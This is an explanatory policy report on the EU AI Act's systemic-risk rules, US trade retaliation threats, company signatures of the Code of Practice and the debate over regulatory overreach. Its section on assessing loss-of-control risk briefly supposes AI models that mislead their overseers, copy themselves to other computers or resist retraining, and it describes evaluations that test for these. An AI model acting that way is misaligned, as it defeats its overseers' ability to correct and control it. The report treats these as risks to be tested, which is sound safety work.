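At a House hearing on 16 April, the Republican congressman Ben Cline asked what USTR would do about the DMA, the planned Digital Networks Act, the Cloud and AI Development Act, European digital services taxes and the EU Space Act. He did not list the AI Act, which is separate from the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposal mainly about computing capacity. Greer replied that his staff were making an inventory of unfair foreign laws, and that he would have to hire a policy specialist and one or two lawyers for each Section 301 case.

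In the same exchange, while talking about South Korea, Greer argued more broadly that Congress, not foreign jurisdictions, should decide how to control American technology companies. By that principle, the AI Act is objectionable whatever its contents, because it lets a foreign regulator supervise American developers. A week later, he told another House committee that he hoped to see "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU on digital regulation (The Korea Times, 2026).

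The steel tariff was still 50% when Šefčovič returned from Washington at the end of April with a plan for a "digital dialogue". He told Corlin and Tadeo (2026), in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, that the EU could not give up anything in its legislation but was ready to talk. He suggested discussing what children see on their screens and how to keep digital markets competitive, which correspond to the DSA and the DMA, but did not mention frontier AI. The Americans did not want to revive the Biden-era Trade and Technology Council and preferred direct talks on specific issues.

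Some outside the government were already preparing for the talks to fail. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), published in June, proposed an investigation of the DMA and set out the grounds for it. The think tank pointed out that two earlier attempts at transatlantic cooperation had produced many meetings but few results.

By 21 July, 25 House members had also written to Trump, urging him to open a Section 301 investigation into the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. They expected the Commission to fine Google, and on 23 July it fined the company €890 million under the DMA for using its app store and search engine to steer people towards its own services.

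Greer responded the same day. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he said that the EU's fines on Google alone totaled more than 2% of the EU budget. He also said that two other recent DMA decisions, on Android and Google Search, amounted to forced technology transfer and theft of intellectual property. He said he was trying to settle American concerns about the DMA "and other actions" through dialogue, but that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". He did not specify the other actions.

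Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices on 24 July. In a post, he accused the EU of "ROBBING" American companies and named Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon among others. He promised "a substantial TARIFF" as soon as possible and predicted that the fines would be "entirely reversed", according to Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. Under Section 301, the US could impose tariffs in response to a European fine but could not cancel it.

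The fines Trump complained about could not have come from the AI Act's model rules, because he wrote the post nine days before the AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules.

### What has happened since July

Trump described his post as formal notice of an investigation, but the law requires a different procedure. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) welcomed the announcement and treated the investigation as already starting. It is unclear whether USTR has since requested consultations and called for comments, so it is also unclear whether the case will ever include the AI Act. The lawmakers' letter, the Google fine and Greer's statement suggest a case focused on the DMA, with the DSA as the most likely addition.

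In the Commission's first response, spokeswoman Paula Pinho said that Washington had called for dialogue, "which we fully embrace", but that the EU would preserve its regulatory autonomy (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, expected the US to take further action.

Tariffs on the EU did follow in 2026, but for other reasons.

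| Subject of the Section 301 action | What the US has done | Does it concern EU technology rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods made with forced labour | Announced tariffs on more than 60 countries on 23 July 2026 | No |
| Manufacturing overcapacity | Opened in March 2026; proposed tariffs in November | No |
| Digital services taxes | Investigations under way, according to Steptoe | Yes, but only taxes |
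| Fines on American technology companies | Trump announced an investigation on 24 July 2026; formal status unclear | Yes, mainly the DMA |

The Steptoe entry comes from the law firm's analysis *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. Digital services taxes have also drawn the harshest threat, a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that plan new ones, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

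In the overcapacity case, USTR took comments until mid-April and held hearings in early May, according to EY's *US Trade Representative initiates Section 301 investigations into structural excess capacity* (2026), and reached its findings in late November. It proposed a 15% duty on many EU goods, to take effect no earlier than 2027. A digital case opened in late July and handled at the same speed would produce findings around April 2027.

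EUalive reports that in the November proposal, USTR reserved the option of raising the EU's rate to 20% if it judges ongoing talks and existing commitments "unsatisfactory". One of those commitments is to address unjustified digital trade barriers, and Greer has said he reads it differently from the Commission. He could in principle cite a digital dispute as a reason for the higher rate, but this is only an inference, because the case itself is about factories.

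### How the EU could retaliate

The EU's simplest option is to impose its own tariffs. The EU adopted a package of countermeasures on 24 July 2025, three days before the deal, and suspended them from 7 August, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU, US publish Joint Statement on transatlantic trade and investment*.

The EU can also withhold the tariff cuts it promised. The European Parliament stopped work on those cuts for American goods after Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. In March 2026 the Commission asked it to resume, even though 7% of EU exports, by the Commission's estimate, still faced American tariffs above the agreed 15%, as Euronews (2026) reported. Parliament later ratified the deal but added a safeguard clause that voids the agreement and lets the EU retaliate if Washington imposes rates above 15%. The 20% option would exceed that limit. The Commission responded to the November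 proposal by telling Washington to respect the cap, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*. An American official said the duties would be consistent with the deal.

The safeguard clause protects the 15% cap, regardless of the reason for a tariff. If the US punished the EU for a technology rule but stayed under 15%, the clause would not apply. Brussels accepted the forced-labour tariffs in July because the US had stayed under the cap.

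The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, covers cases where another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a particular policy. The Commission examines the case, and the member states decide whether it amounts to coercion by qualified majority, a weighted vote that no single country can block. The EU must then try to negotiate a solution. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude companies from public contracts or limit intellectual property protection.

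Because a threat is enough, the December post and Trump's July announcement both look like plausible cases. Lutnick's steel offer is harder to classify because he proposed to lower an existing tariff rather than add one. But the procedure takes months, and its strongest measures would also hurt Europeans. Restrictions on American digital services could extend to the AI models that most German companies using AI rely on.

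### How strong is the link to the systemic-risk obligations?

The link between trade and EU technology rules in general is documented. In an interview, Lutnick offered lower steel tariffs in exchange for weaker rules. USTR published its threat against European companies, and Trump announced an investigation the day after the Google fine. When these officials specified the rules, they usually named the DMA, the DSA or digital taxes.

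The evidence linking the AI Act to tariffs is incomplete and mostly secondhand. The US Mission's letter of April 2025 asked for changes to the Act, but press accounts do not link the letter to a tariff threat. NetChoice interpreted the 2025 list of trade barriers as covering the Act, though USTR can list a barrier for years without acting on it. The July 2025 news article listed AI rules among the targets of the American campaign, and in November Virkkunen discussed easing those rules with Lutnick and Greer. Together, these reports make it likely that American trade officials would welcome a weaker AI Act, but they do not establish that anyone threatened tariffs or offered tariff relief to get one.

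The link to the systemic-risk obligations themselves is inferred from broad language: the February 2025 memorandum's attack on foreign regulation that inhibits American companies, the undefined "digital trade barriers" in the joint statement, and Greer's view that Congress should control American technology companies. All of these could cover a duty to test whether a model can help build weapons, but as far as the record shows, none was written with that duty in mind.

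The inference has become stronger since the Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August. The July confrontation began with a fine on an American company, and Trump objected to Europeans taking money from American firms, not to anything specific to the DMA. A large fine on OpenAI or Google for a missing risk assessment would give him the same reason to object.

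## Which American companies signed the Code of Practice, which refused, and what difference does it make?

Most leading American AI developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, a few months after their government had objected to the draft. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted all three chapters. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused the whole Code. The AI Act binds all of them equally, but signing changes how a company shows that it complies.

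| Company | Chapters signed | Date of announcement | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three | 11 July 2025 | The Code fits its existing safety practices and its plans for Europe |
| Meta | None | 18 July 2025 | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go beyond the Act |
| Anthropic | All three | 21 July 2025 | The Code promotes transparency and builds on its own safety policy |
| Google | All three | 30 July 2025 | Access to AI tools for Europeans, with reservations |
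| Microsoft | All three | 31 July 2025 | Trust in its models and its record of following EU law |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | 31 July 2025 | It supports AI safety but objects to the rest |
| Amazon | All three | On the first list, 1 August 2025 | None known |

These choices match the European Commission's list of signatories as of September 2026. The first list had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Between April and September 2026, eight small firms disappeared from the list and one joined, but no American frontier developer changed its position.

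Nvidia and Inflection, which Epoch AI counted among the seven American developers above the computing threshold, are not on the list of signatories either. They attracted less attention than Meta, which Euronews described in July 2025 as the only American tech giant to have said it would not sign. Amazon and Microsoft signed even though Epoch had found no model above the threshold from either.

### Meta's refusal

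Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign, eight days after the Code came out. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". CIO Dive (2025) also quotes his prediction that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". TipRanks reported that he cited 44 large European companies that had asked for a delay, including Bosch, Siemens and Airbus.

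Kaplan did not specify which measures went beyond the Act, so his complaint could apply to any of the three chapters. His complaint resembles the US government's request in April that the Code stay closer to the Act. The European Commission replies in its questions and answers that the Code creates no new obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones.

Some of the legal uncertainty Kaplan complained about was real when he wrote, although legal certainty is the main thing the Commission offers signatories. The Commission published its guidelines on the model rules that same day. They covered basic questions such as which models count and when a developer can use the open-source exemptions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025). The Commission had also not yet confirmed the Code as an adequate way to comply. It did so two weeks later, but Meta still did not sign.

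Meta has since signed a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content such as deepfakes, as Article 50 of the Act requires. Its European policy chief, Markus Reinisch, announced the decision in July 2026 in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). He wrote that the signature reflected Meta's long-standing efforts to help people identify such content, but warned that too many labels could overwhelm them. He did not mention the general-purpose Code.

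PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, points out that a company can reject one code and accept the other without contradiction. Meta accepted the second code, so it evidently doesn't object in principle to voluntary codes that the Commission endorses. It probably rejected the first because it disliked something about that particular code.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported.

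xAI therefore accepted the chapter that corresponds to the systemic-risk obligations and rejected the two that apply to every provider. If the safety duties were what American developers minded most, a company choosing chapter by chapter should have done the reverse. The think tank Bruegel (2025) offers one explanation. It considers the transparency and safety chapters easy to comply with and sees copyright as the difficult part.

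That explanation is incomplete, because xAI also turned down the transparency chapter. Accepting the safety chapter may have required little of xAI, since each signatory decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and signing doesn't show how thoroughly xAI tests its models. Still, xAI is the only American frontier developer that publicly accepted the safety duties while objecting to the rest of the code.

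Under the European Commission's rules for signing, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits only for the duties that chapter covers, so xAI must show in another way that it meets Article 53. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has responded to the Act's other transparency rules. It said it would add invisible watermarks to text from its Grok models from 7 November 2026 to comply with the Act, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026).

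### The companies that signed everything

The day after the Code came out, OpenAI said it would sign. It was the second leading developer to do so, after France's Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that the Code reinforced measures it already had, including its Preparedness Framework, a policy dating from 2023 for testing models for severe risks.

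OpenAI was also open about its commercial interest. It said EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers, software developers and business customers. In the same announcement, it launched a European expansion that included data centres and partnerships with governments. It asked for simpler rules too, mainly to help European start-ups.

Anthropic followed on 21 July, announcing that it would sign the Code, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its statement was the most supportive of regulation itself. Anthropic wrote that the industry needs rules that hold companies accountable for documenting how they identify, assess and reduce risks. It said the frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tightens safeguards as its models become more capable. It also wanted the Code to stay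 flexible, because the industry is still working out how to assess some risks.

Google signed with reservations. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the final version was better than the early drafts but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing AI in Europe. He had three concerns:

- departures from EU copyright law;
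- steps that slow approvals;
- requirements that expose trade secrets.

The US government had raised copyright and trade secrets in its April comments on the draft, so it agreed with Google on part of the problem. Walker's concern about approvals is harder to interpret, because the Act does not make developers wait for permission to release a model. He may have meant the time that assessments and paperwork add before a release. He did not criticise the duty to assess systemic risks.

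On the day Meta refused to sign, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company probably would. He told Reuters that Microsoft still needed to read the documents but welcomed its direct contact with the AI Office (*Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025). Nanna-Louise Linde, who runs Microsoft's European government affairs, confirmed on 31 July that it would sign. CIO Dive quotes her as saying that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models, support European AI and demonstrate its compliance with EU law. She added that the Act was complex and "would benefit from simplification".

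### What a signature changes legally

A signatory must show that it follows the Code, and the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on checking this. A company that has not signed must first persuade the AI Office that its own method meets the Act, and then show that it follows that method.

A company that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, throughout each model's life. The Commission says this is because the office will know less about how such a company works. The think tank interface (2025) expected this extra scrutiny to make the Code the practical choice for most developers.

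Signing may also reduce a fine, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. The reduction could be large for a company of Meta's size. PPC Land reports that Meta's revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If revenue continued at that rate for a full year, the maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be about $6.8 billion.

Another advantage of signing has expired. The AI Office promised that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. This helped them less than it seems, since the office could not enforce the duties against anyone until 2 August 2026. The European Commission says it now uses fines to enforce full compliance, including by signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission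 was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Signing also has a drawback. The Code is far more detailed than Article 55, so a signatory gives the AI Office a longer list of specific things to check. A company that does not sign keeps more freedom over its methods but has to defend them.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that when the Commission confirmed the Code, the US government accused it of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since the Act allows companies to refuse and Meta has done so for more than a year. But the Commission does put some pressure on companies to sign. It warns non-signatories to expect closer supervision, and it can fine signatories less.

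### How a non-signatory would show that it has assessed loss of control

If an American company that has not signed the Code releases a new model in Europe that took more than 10^25 operations to train, it has to decide what to do about loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories must assess.

Article 55 requires the company to assess systemic risks but does not list them. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Leaving it out of the assessment would therefore be unwise, even though it is more speculative than hacking.

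The European Commission's instructions for providers require a company that has not signed the Code to report to the AI Office on how it intends to comply with the EU's rules. The Commission suggests that the report include a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. A signatory would instead send its safety framework and a report on the model.

For loss of control, the comparison might go as follows:

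1. **The causes of the risk.** Say the company has tested for two of the causes that the Code mentions, by checking whether its model misleads the people overseeing it and whether it tries to copy itself to another computer. It has never tested whether the model resists retraining, so it has found a gap.
2. **The missing test.** The company can run one, for example by telling the model in a simulation that engineers will change its goals and watching whether it interferes. Or it can argue that another measure covers the same danger, such as keeping the model away from the systems that control its training.
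3. **The decision to release.** The Act contains no numerical limit, so the company has to explain, as a signatory would, why it considers the remaining risk low enough.
4. **The people responsible.** The Code asks signatories to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company might show that one executive answers for loss-of-control risk and that a separate team checks the executive's decisions.

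The AI Office could accept this, or use its enforcement powers to check the results and demand changes. The company could keep selling the model in the meantime unless the Commission restricted it.

A signatory would do much the same work as a non-signatory, and would also choose many of its own tests and its own limit. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office has little control over such choices, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. This weakness affects both signatories and non-signatories, although the office is likely to ask non-signatories more questions.

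The gap analysis also limits what Meta gains by refusing to sign. Meta considers parts of the Code excessive, but the AI Office will probably compare Meta's measures with the Code anyway. Meta can still argue that the Act does not require a particular step that signatories have agreed to take.

### Reasons the companies did not give

Amazon does not seem to have explained why it signed, but it already had a policy of the kind the safety chapter asks for. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework describes how the company keeps its models from exposing capabilities that could create severe risks, in line with voluntary commitments the company endorsed in Korea. Signing takes less work for a company that already does much of what the code asks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both gave this as a reason. But this should also have made signing easier for Meta, which had published its own Frontier AI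 Framework in February 2025.

Open release is a more specific explanation for Meta's refusal to sign. In 2025 Meta was the best-known American company publishing the weights of its largest models. Once the weights are public, anyone can run and modify a copy, and the developer can't monitor every use or recall the model. This makes it harder to carry out the Code's checks throughout a model's life. But Article 55 applies to open models with systemic risk whether or not the developer signs, and Mistral, which also releases open models, signed in full. The quoted parts of Kaplan's post do not mention open release.

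xAI and Google have said they object to the Code's copyright provisions, but Meta's objection to them is only inferred. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the copyright chapter asks companies to respect website owners' opt-outs when they collect training data and to limit output that infringes copyright. All the large developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, so these commitments would constrain all of them. If copyright were Meta's only problem, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, and it still can, because the Code has no deadline for signing. Either Meta also objects to something in the safety chapter, or it does not want to endorse any part of the Code.

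Business in Europe probably influenced other companies' decisions as well as OpenAI's. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell AI to European firms and public bodies through their cloud services, and these customers may prefer a supplier that the regulator trusts. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and few advertisers are likely to care whether it signed, although it also has a lot of European revenue to protect. None of these companies described its decision in quite those terms.

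American politics does not explain well which companies signed and which refused. Kaplan cited European businesses in his post, and most of Meta's American rivals signed despite their government's opposition. The Commission lets signatories withdraw at any time. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and if it updates the text, it will ask the companies to sign again.

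## Do the accusations of overreach hold up?

Critics make five main accusations against the EU's rules for the most capable models: that the Code adds duties the Act does not contain, that the rules single out American companies, that they govern what happens inside American laboratories, that the fines are out of proportion, and that the costs help China. There is some truth in all five. The complaint about the Code has the best legal basis, although it mostly concerns one requirement. The complaint about China has the least evidence. Other critics think the obligations are too weak, and some of their points are stronger than the accusations of overreach.

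### Does the Code demand more than the Act?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers made the most careful case that the Code overreaches in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), written about the third draft. He starts from the Code's purpose, which is to explain how companies can meet duties that legislators have already passed. He expected the Commission to approve it through an implementing act, an executive measure that, under settled EU case law, may neither amend nor supplement a law. Companies can refuse the Code in theory, but Ebers expected it to shape how the Commission enforces the Act, so anything extra in the Code would become a duty that no legislature had voted for.

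His main example was the draft's requirement that providers get an outside assessment of a model's systemic risks before release. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who should do the testing. The only guidance is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose but creates no duties of its own. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114* text, testing can be "internal or independent external", as appropriate.

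Industry fought the requirement for external evaluation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the final Code still makes it mandatory in most cases, despite earlier talk of dropping it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

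The other differences between the Act and the Code are less clear-cut.

| Subject | The Act | The Code | Does the Code go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Internal or external testers, as appropriate | The company and, by default, outside evaluators | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | An "adequate" level | A minimum type of attacker and a list of measures | It mostly adds detail |
| Assessment before release | Evaluation, particularly before first release | A full assessment, and no release if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Slightly |
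| Reports to the AI Office | Serious incidents, and technical documentation on request | Also a report on each model, including development plans for the next six months | Yes |
| Publication of safety results | No explicit duty | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Yes, with conditions |

Samwald and colleagues define "adequate" cybersecurity as protection against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Signatories must also guard against insiders, including the AI model itself. The measures include encrypting the model's weights and keeping a register of every device that stores a copy. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and a model less capable than one already available for public download is exempt. These requirements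 are detailed, but it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce "adequate" security without something like them.

The assessment before release also has a solid legal basis, because Recital 114 mentions evaluation before a model first goes on the market. The reporting duty has a weaker one. A signatory must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and the report should cover any new scaling laws (regularities in how performance grows with computation or data) that suggest new ways to improve models. Such plans and findings are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and Article 55 does not mention them.

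Heather (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, made similar complaints to a House subcommittee on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby. He objected to "extensive publication mandates" in the draft Code and to testing by "undefined third parties". The final Code defines these parties, requiring them to have expertise in the risk and in evaluation, handle information securely, and be financially independent of the company.

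The Commission's formal reply is that the Code is voluntary and consistent with the Act. The Commission found the Code adequate, which was a lesser step than the implementing act Ebers had in mind and does not give the Code general validity. His constitutional argument therefore does not quite apply. His practical argument is stronger, because the AI Office expects companies that refused to sign the Code to compare their own measures with it.

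Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, instead defend external testing on its merits. They compare internal testing to companies writing and grading their own exams. They point out that EU law requires independent checks on medical devices, machinery and the largest online platforms, and argue that it should do the same for AI models. This is a good argument for the policy, but it doesn't address Ebers's complaint, which was about who may impose the requirement, whether or not it is reasonable.

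A better legal defence rests on Article 55, which requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use outside evaluators for some dangerous capabilities. If outside testing has become part of the state of the art, the Act itself arguably requires it. However, Recital 114 explicitly allows internal testing, which weakens this defence.

The accusation of overreach holds for external evaluation and parts of the reporting, where the Code turns an option in the Act into the default for signatories and puts some pressure on companies that haven't signed. The accusation does not hold for the Safety and Security chapter as a whole. The drafters also cut some of what critics disliked. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final text has less detail on what a company's risk framework must contain and relies more on general principles.

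Some members of the European Parliament had the opposite worry about the draft. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) stressed that the Act protects fundamental rights, democracy and the environment as well as health and safety. They cited case law that reserves essential rules for the legislature. Ebers used much the same principle to argue that the drafters had added too much.

### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

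The systemic-risk obligations fall mostly on American companies, and nobody seriously disputes this. The disagreement is over whether an uneven effect amounts to discrimination.

Heather argues in the testimony that the effect is deliberate. Heather quotes von der Leyen and French President Emmanuel Macron on technological sovereignty, and suggests that such language may be a pretext for barriers against foreign companies. Heather also objects to the draft Code's lighter requirements for small firms, and fears they are "meant to bolster European firms at the expense of U.S. tech companies". If a safety rule exists because a model is dangerous, the size of the company arguably shouldn't matter.

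Under the final chapter, small and medium-sized companies can put less detail in their model reports and ask the AI Office for help. This relief is small, and a start-up in California qualifies for it on the same terms as one in Paris. In any case, few small companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations.

A draft EU cybersecurity certification scheme would have discriminated against foreign suppliers. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, objected to it because it would have required suppliers to have a local presence and effectively set a quota of zero for foreign ones. The AI Act contains no such quota. Its rules for AI models require foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but that is a small expense for a company that can train a frontier model.

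Greer's view that effects matter has a basis in trade law. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization treaty, a country that has opened a sector must treat foreign services no worse than similar domestic ones. Rules that are identical for companies of every nationality can still break the treaty if they change the conditions of competition in favour of domestic companies.

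The United States would still have a difficult case. It would first have to show that the EU's commitments cover AI models, which did not exist in anything like their present form when countries negotiated the treaty in the early 1990s. It would then have to identify a similar European service that gets better treatment. Mistral, the most obvious comparison, has the same duties as OpenAI. The United States would have to point instead to smaller European models, which are exempt from the systemic-risk obligations, but small American models are exempt too. Finally, the EU could invoke the treaty's exceptions for measures that protect public order or human life and health.

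Scholars have not examined this question in depth. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) tested the AI Act against the services treaty and a second treaty on technical rules for products, and found that it could conflict with both. But it analysed the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring, not the duties of model providers. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) covers general-purpose models and the Act's reach beyond Europe. Both works predate the Code's first draft, so neither addresses the measures that companies now complain about most.

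On the current evidence, the rules do affect companies unevenly, but the case that they were designed to discriminate is weak. The computing threshold is a crude measure of danger, but the same threshold applies to every company. If anything, fixed costs such as hiring evaluators take a larger share of Mistral's revenue than of Google's. The best evidence of intent is the talk of sovereignty, which is mostly about cloud computing, chips and industrial policy and has little to do with testing whether a model can help make weapons.

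However, Section 301 lets the US government decide for itself what counts as discriminatory, so the EU could face tariffs even if the US had a weak case at the World Trade Organization.

### Does the EU regulate what happens in the United States?

Trump's memorandum of February 2025 made this complaint about foreign regulation in general. The Heartland Institute, a conservative and libertarian think tank, raised it again after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice* (Hackney), its analyst Jack McPherrin argues that decisions about American AI should "remain accountable to Americans". Heartland adds that keeping separate versions of a product is expensive, so global companies have reason to apply European standards everywhere, and American users would then get AI shaped by rules they had no say in.

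How much American conduct do the rules cover? Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model in Texas and plans to sell it in Europe.

1. **Planning.** The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page gives the reason: training takes a lot of planning, and developers allocate the computing power in advance. The notice may therefore be due before training has finished.
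2. **Training.** The company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as after a certain amount of computation. It may continue development only if it judges the risk acceptable.
3. **Storage.** It does background checks on staff who could get access to the unreleased weights, and restricts who can enter the data centre.
4. **Final testing.** It gives outside evaluators access to the model, including a version with few or no safeguards.

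All of this happens in the United States before anyone in Europe has used the model, so the accusation is right as a description of what the rules do.

The EU argues that these duties apply only to companies that choose to sell in Europe. A company that sells only in America can ignore all four steps.

American regulators do the same in other industries. The Food and Drug Administration inspects factories in India and Europe that make medicines for American patients, because testing the finished pill would not reveal every manufacturing problem. The same reasoning applies to AI models. Inspection at the point of sale will not help once someone has stolen the weights, and a company that looks for dangerous abilities only after release may find them too late.

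The defence is less convincing for models that a company keeps to itself. The Act's rules on market placement have an exception for models used purely for internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It is unclear how this fits with the Act's exemption for research and development before release, and no court has settled the matter. If a developer used an unreleased model in its American offices to write code for products it sells in Europe, the research exemption suggests that the Act would not apply to the model, while the lack of an internal-use exception suggests that it would.

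Heartland's point about spillover is also stronger for safety duties than for most European technology law. American firms have sometimes responded to EU rules by changing only the services they offer in Europe, as The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes. A company can switch off a feature for users in Germany, but protections against theft and most testing apply to the model itself, and so affect users everywhere. Americans therefore get the effects of the European rules without having voted for them, although those effects include better-guarded and better-tested models.

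The Code makes one concession to American sovereignty. Companies must give the AI Office their model reports unredacted, except where "national security laws" require redactions. If Congress classified certain test results on biological weapons, for example, an American signatory could black them out.

The legitimacy of this reach depends on whether a government may make access to its market conditional on how a foreign company makes its product. Both the US and the EU have long assumed that it may. Frontier AI is unusual because Europe has few developers of its own, so in practice the EU's rules apply mainly to American companies.

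### Are the fines out of proportion?

Nagrath makes the argument with Microsoft's accounts. Because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover, revenue from unrelated products, such as office software and video games, raises the possible fine for a mistake with an AI model. A comparison with a company that sells nothing but AI shows how much, using the 3% maximum for model providers and not the 7% for banned practices:

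| | Microsoft | A hypothetical company that only sells AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total annual revenue | $281.7 billion | $13 billion |
| AI revenue | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Maximum fine at 3% of total revenue | $8.5 billion | $390 million |
| Maximum fine as a share of AI revenue | 65% | 3% |

If both companies broke the same rule in the same way, Microsoft's maximum fine would be almost 22 times as high.

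The example's two figures do not quite match, and both are now old. The $13 billion is an annual rate that Microsoft reported in January 2025, while the $281.7 billion is its total for the financial year that ended that June. As Nagrath acknowledges, the $13 billion also includes infrastructure, which the Act does not regulate, so the regulated part of the business is an even smaller share of the total. But Epoch AI found no Microsoft model above the threshold, so Microsoft may not have any systemic-risk obligations. It would still face the same 3% maximum for breaking the ordinary duties of model providers.

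The EU presumably bases fines on worldwide turnover because a fine has to be large enough to change a company's behaviour, and one based on European AI revenue might be trivial for a conglomerate. The 3% maximum is also low by the EU's own standards, compared with 4% under the GDPR, 6% under the DSA and 10% under the DMA.

An actual fine would also likely be far below the maximum. Under Article 101, the European Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, well under 1% of its parent company's annual revenue, although the law allowed up to 10%. An $8.5 billion fine for one missing risk assessment would be very hard to defend in court.

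Nagrath does not mention another imbalance. A model provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information faces the same 3% maximum as one that fails to protect its model from theft. Elsewhere in the Act, the maximum for misleading the authorities is 1%, according to Steptoe's table of penalties. The stricter treatment may be justified, since the AI Office depends heavily on what developers report about their models. Still, a company could in principle be fined billions for errors in the information it submits.

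The complaint is therefore right that the maximum fine can be far out of proportion to a diversified company's AI business, but that is little guide to the fines such a company should expect. Europe has no conglomerate that trains frontier models, but one that did would have the same problem.

### Do compliance costs help China?

This accusation holds up only if complying with the rules costs American developers a lot, Chinese developers escape most of that cost, and the money comes out of research that would have kept America ahead. Nagrath adds that Chinese companies could use the savings to expand in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, where neither American nor Chinese companies' sales depend on EU rules.

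The first of these is the weakest, because nobody seems to have measured what the systemic-risk obligations cost. Nagrath calls the compliance costs "significant" but gives no figure. Soder and Oueslati, on the other side, call the cost of third-party assessments "minimal" for companies that spend millions or billions on training, but that is not a measurement either.

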